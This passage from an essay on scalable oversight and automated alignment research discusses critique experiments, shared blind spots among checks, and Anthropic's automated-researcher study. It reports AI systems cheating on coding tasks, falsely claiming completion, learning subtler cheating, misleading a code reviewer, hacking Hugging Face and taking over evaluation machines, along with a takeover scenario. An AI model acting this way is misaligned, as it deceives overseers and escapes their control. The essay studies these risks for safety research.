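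This experiment measured overhead with honest machines, so the evidence that the method protects against cheating comes from the mathematical proof. That protection fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about the earlier questions.

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that the model did the computation correctly. The classifier guessed the right digit on just 59.4% of individual views. If a computation relies on human judgements that are systematically wrong, the verifier will confirm a wrong answer.

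Requiring robustness and stability excludes some of the work people most want critics for. A majority vote over many studies can still be right despite a few errors, but one line can make a program insecure, and one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken. That decision isn't robust either if the only evidence is in one paragraph. People can sometimes add redundancy, for instance by asking for many overlapping tests of the same program, but where they can't, somebody still has to find the flaw.

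### Criticising the critique

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of that critique might be easier still. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could supervise stronger systems by judging successive levels of critique. They reason that each level identifies the important points for the next, so the judge has less to search through.

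In their first experiments, 32 people with bachelor's degrees did all the work. Some answered multiple-choice exam questions. Others read two answers to a question, wrote a critique and gave their own verdict. Another group read the two answers and two of these critiques, then gave a further verdict. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% for the critiques and 91% for the critiques of critiques. Accuracy also rose at each stage on the other four exams, which tested English, Chinese, logic and visual reasoning.

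Part of this improvement comes from using more people. One critique of a critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took roughly the same effort. On the mathematics questions, a vote among five people's answers got 82%, and a vote among critiques got 87%. Across the five exams, critiques of critiques beat the better of these votes by at most four percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 64 questions on each exam, and on one exam they tied. These results are weak evidence that critiques of critiques did much better than voting.

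Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of two Qwen2.5 models on questions that the models answered better than the people did. The last three columns show how often people reached the right answer after reading the models' answers alone, with the models' critiques added, and with their critiques of those critiques added as well.

| Exam and model | Person alone | Model alone | With answers | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
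|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44% | 46% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 34% | 52% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B | 34% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People who read the models' answers did better than people or models alone, which is encouraging. The results at the higher levels are less convincing, because the last step lowered accuracy in three of the four rows and the second-to-last step lowered it in the fourth. With so few questions, some of these changes are probably noise.

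Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for testing whether people can choose between different answers, but it removes the cases in which a model makes the same mistake every time, which is when a supervisor would most need help.

In the experiments with models at every level, when a small Qwen model read two wrong answers, its critique reached the right one only 1.1% of the time. For a small Gemma model, the figure was 13.6%. Two levels further up, when both critiques that the model read were wrong, the figures were 1.3% for Qwen and 2.7% for Gemma. When one input was right and the other wrong, both models did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. These models were small even for their time, and current ones are probably better critics, but adding levels doesn't help if each one only chooses among the mistakes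 of the level below.

Wen and colleagues could tell that accuracy had risen because all of these questions had standard answers. On the English exam with the smaller model, people became slightly more confident at the last step even though their accuracy fell, and anyone without the answers could easily have mistaken that confidence for improvement.

### Small steps between generations

People may never have to check a vastly superhuman system directly. Each trusted system could help them check a slightly stronger successor, as in the chains that Engels and colleagues modelled. Leike's plan to hand alignment research to a model about as good as people depends on an early step in such a chain.

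There is a good argument for accepting the current system's help at every step. If the system is trustworthy, people will be better at checking the next one with its help than without it. If it isn't, they have already failed to align a weaker system, so they would be unlikely to do better with a stronger one by themselves. But people may not know whether the current system is trustworthy, and if it isn't, they might have stopped before building the next one had they not accepted its help.

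The chain could also break if one generation is much more capable than the last. The size of each step depends on choices about training and release as well as on the technology, and a company in a hurry may not wait for each generation to finish checking the next. Steps that look small on coding tests may also be large in other areas. A system could improve slightly at programming and greatly at persuasion, and its predecessor's code reviews would reveal very little about the change in persuasion.

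Shared mistakes are perhaps the more serious problem. Suppose five generations each have a 50% chance of missing a certain flaw. The flaw gets past all five about 3% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 50% of the time, as with a single check, if they all make the same mistakes. Training each generation on its predecessor's verdicts would tend to make them share mistakes, because each would learn the previous one's errors along with its good judgement.

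On the other hand, a later generation of AI systems can correct an earlier one's work. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found errors in problems that expert mathematicians had already reviewed. To correct an earlier AI system in this way, a later one has to notice the mistake, report it, and explain it well enough for people to confirm it.

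## The case for doubt: errors that survive every check

A later system can't correct a mistake in time if the mistake was deploying that system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a large body of safety research that looks convincing, survives extensive human review and wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe. The paper is about automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, but most of its reasons apply wherever people approve work they can't fully judge, with or without a critic's help.

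### The argument, premise by premise

The paper examines a plan similar to Leike's. Agents study how to make the next generation of AI safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers put the new agents to work on the generation after that. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred systems rated at 1% risk is scheming.

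The first premise is that nobody can make such an estimate without doing fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, judge how much this reveals about its behaviour when the stakes are real, and then combine many such results. Work that looks crisp also requires similar judgements. For example, an agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what it sees and what to report.

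Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science to support the second premise, that people do misjudge such tasks. Whole fields have held on to bad ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

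Physics recovered because later work exposed the mistake. The third premise is that safety research can't rely on later correction, since an overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. So agents have to do these tasks well the first time, which training on human approval can't ensure.

These errors can occur even if no agent wants to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and ask what happens if the agents doing the research are merely imperfect. This makes their argument harder to rebut, because evidence that an agent isn't scheming wouldn't show that its research is right. Agents that aren't scheming can also behave badly. The paper cites AI companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

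### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human research also contains errors that nobody has noticed, so the argument needs some reason to expect worse from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A person is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check.
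- Agents with the same weights, training data and training methods produce correlated work, and current models' errors do overlap.
- Agents can write far more research than people, which leaves less time to review each paper and makes the connections between papers harder to follow.
- Solutions for superhuman systems may use concepts or patterns that people can't follow, and people can't find the errors in an argument they don't understand.

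These reasons vary in strength. Volume is already a problem in software, while arguments beyond human understanding are mostly a prediction. Unfamiliar mistakes could be easier to catch, since a reviewer who does look at the file name will see the problem at once. Human scientists' work is also correlated, because they share textbooks, methods and fashions, and the paper doesn't estimate how much more correlated the agents' work would be.

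### Training against a critic

The first reason applies directly to critics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system writes 1,000 answers, 300 of which are flawed. A critic catches 90% of the flaws and never rejects a sound answer. Developers reject the 270 answers it catches and accept the other 730, so the share of accepted answers with a flaw is

$$\frac{30}{700+30}\approx4.1\%$$

Now the developers reward the system for answers that the critic accepts. It still writes 300 flawed answers, but their flaws gradually shift towards the kinds that the critic misses, until half of them escape. The share becomes

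$$\frac{150}{700+150}\approx17.6\%$$

The critic hasn't changed, so it still catches 90% of the old planted bugs. Its objections have fallen from 270 to 150, which looks like progress. If the developers assume that it still catches 90% of all flaws, they will conclude that the system now makes about 167 flawed answers and that the critic misses only about 17 of them, or 2% of the accepted answers. The true percentage is almost nine times as high.

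A critic's catch rate can also fall for a harmless reason. Suppose training fixes 240 of the 270 flaws that the critic would have caught. Half of the 60 flawed answers left escape the critic, but only $30/970$, or about 3.1%, of accepted answers have a flaw. Training against a critic therefore does harm when it replaces visible flaws with hidden ones, but it can help when it removes visible flaws without adding new ones.

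Both probably happen. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) write in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. That is the harmful kind of shift, but "sometimes" could mean rarely or often, and cheating may respond to training differently from honest mistakes.

Developers could find out which is happening by having experts closely examine a random sample of accepted answers. A sample of 100 would contain about 18 flawed answers in the harmful case and about three in the harmless one. But if the experts miss the same flaws as the critic, the two cases look alike.

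### Checks with the same blind spot

Adding more checks could make a missed flaw much less likely if the checks fail independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten independent checks each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. The chance that all ten miss it is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the flaw falls into a blind spot that all ten share. To keep each check's overall miss rate at 20%, let each one miss about 15.8% of the flaws outside the blind spot. Then

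$$P(\text{all ten miss})=0.05+0.95\times0.158^{10}\approx5\%$$

Three checks reduce the figure to about 5.4%, and the other seven lower it by less than half a percentage point. No number of checks of the same kind will bring it below 5%. Yet someone who tested each check separately would find a 20% miss rate in both cases.

A similar problem arises when every study is sound but people combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts with even odds and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of safety, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If the shared assumption means that the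 other nine results would match the first whether or not the system is scheming, all ten papers provide only as much evidence as one. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%.

Some shared assumptions are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may not matter until something changes. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong compares this to the models banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations between loans from a period when house prices had only risen, so each model looked right until prices fell.

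An assessor could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing debate methods don't solve the problem, because they break a claim into parts but lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

This criticism is a little too strong for prover-estimator debate, because its stability condition limits the total risk even if errors occur together. In the earlier example about drug studies, the chance that the majority was wrong was at most four times the chance of an error in any one study. But if a shared assumption gives every study a 5% chance of being wrong, that limit is 20%. The limit would be valid, but far too high to justify deploying a dangerous system.

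### What planted bugs could detect

Planted errors are best suited to testing how the volume of work affects review. Researchers can hide known errors in a large collection of papers, give reviewers less and less time for each paper, and see how many errors they still find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with agents' help.

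A planted-bug test can also reveal some of the correlation between critics' errors. If ten critics read the same 100 flawed programs and all ten miss the same five flaws, their failures aren't independent. The critics' individual recall figures wouldn't show this, so researchers have to report how often the critics fail together. Even then, the test can reveal a shared blind spot only if someone has planted a flaw of the kind the critics miss.

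Planted bugs can test whether a critic catches an unfamiliar kind of mistake only after someone has thought of that kind or found an example. A model could plant flaws that no person would invent, which would broaden the test. But a model that can plant a flaw may be quite good at detecting it, and the worst cases are flaws it doesn't recognise as flaws.

Testing critics on arguments people can't follow is harder, though possible in mathematics. Researchers could take a long proof that a computer has verified, introduce an error into one step and see whether people with a critic can find it. There is no comparable way to get a correct argument about whether an AI system is safe.

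Researchers can't detect the effect of optimisation pressure with a fixed set of planted bugs, because training changes the flaws in the system's own work but not the planted ones. They would need to collect new flaws from each version of the system.

### Discounting what agents produce

The most direct replies to the paper seem to be informal. One commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' LessWrong summary expects people to notice that AI research contains errors and to trust it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, wasted effort is the main problem and false confidence is a smaller one.

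This is a good reply to the claim that people will simply believe what they read. But an overall safety assessment must be calibrated and also show low risk. People can keep it calibrated by discounting the evidence, but if they discount it heavily, the assessment may never show that the risk is low. Developers then have to do without the new system or use it anyway. Some would find it hard to wait, since according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will need AI to do safety work once AI improves itself.

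People also have to know how much to discount a model's answers. Knowing that GPT-4 made mistakes didn't stop some participants from becoming more confident in its wrong answers after checking them.

Another commenter, who works on testing robots and similar systems, thinks people can supervise more of the problem than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many of them a system has faced, which turns part of one large judgement into many small checks. The commenter concedes that this doesn't help with correlated evidence and can't show whether a test is relevant to alignment. It should still leave people with fewer hard judgements to make.

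### Stand-ins for a missing answer key

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study hard-to-supervise tasks while keeping an answer key. The first uses tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, as in sandwiching. The second uses completed research that is newer than a model's training data, so researchers know a project's outcome but the model doesn't.

One experiment could test the effect of optimisation pressure directly. Researchers could train a system on the verdicts of non-experts who have a critic's help, and have experts count the flaws in the accepted answers as training goes on. If the experts find more flaws while the non-experts grow more satisfied, training has shifted the errors toward ones the non-experts miss. This would be much more informative than another comparison on old planted bugs. But it couldn't reveal errors that the experts also miss, and it would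 only cover work that experts can follow, whereas overseeing superhuman systems would involve work they can't.

Using completed research makes the tasks more realistic. Evaluators could give an agent the notes and code from the middle of a project, then compare its decisions with what the researchers later learned. But the answer key would reflect the field's current beliefs, including its mistakes. In 1880, a test based on completed physics would have marked a sceptic of the aether wrong. Questions that a decisive experiment has since settled are the safest to use, but many judgements in alignment research are never settled this way.

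The supply of examples is also limited, because each new model has usually learned from more recent papers than the last. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting more by using weaker models with earlier training data. Those examples are useful for comparing oversight methods, but stronger models may make different mistakes.

### Learning from deployment

Many optimists reject the argument's third premise, that safety research can't rely on later correction. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, says in the same article that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth.

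Deployment does reveal errors that no test had found. Christiano and Wiblin describe how AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation. People noticed and can learn from the incident, which supports Garriga-Alonso's view, but Christiano draws the opposite lesson. He thinks an attempted AI takeover would follow almost the same course, differing mainly in that the agents would want to take over completely and would see humans as obstacles.

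The disagreement is partly about which errors can be noticed while they are still small. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Giving a system real power is the most direct way to learn whether it would misuse that power, but also the most dangerous. With safer tests, somebody has to judge whether the results would carry over, which is again a hard-to-supervise task. Deployment can therefore correct many errors in a safety assessment, but it can't reliably correct the most important one, which is wrongly concluding that a system would not misuse real power.

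Developers also have to fix the failures they find. Training a model not to repeat a visible failure may remove the failure's cause or only its visible form, as in the example of training against a critic.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some alignment research has clearer feedback. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that empirical alignment research is much like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The best evidence for this more hopeful view comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

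Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see each other's results but never the test questions. One further benchmark stayed completely hidden. For each visible benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

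A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), and was 82% for deception. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all of the simulated conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, used to provoke bad behaviour.

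The agents also beat 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the lead also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that human ideas for the deception problem closed 20% of the gap on average, but that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

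A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and looked for cheating, so the reviewer and monitor may share the researchers' blind spots. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning.

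The study does partly address the problem of optimisation pressure. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, but it did when the agents optimised for several different benchmarks. So where researchers can build varied tests and keep one secret, they can optimise heavily for a score and still check whether the gain is real.

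The work by Chen and colleagues doesn't answer the main argument, and they don't claim that it does. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they warn that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research. They chose problems where a benchmark, rather than a person's impression, decides whether a method works. People still had to choose the benchmarks and judge what a good score means for a model in use, which is the work the first premise concerns. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups the design of such measures with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable sign of progress. Cotton-Barratt adds that if people are better at designing good training than at measuring alignment, optimising for their best measures could make systems less aligned.

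A final experiment came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimising for the Petri audit that produced these scores, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.
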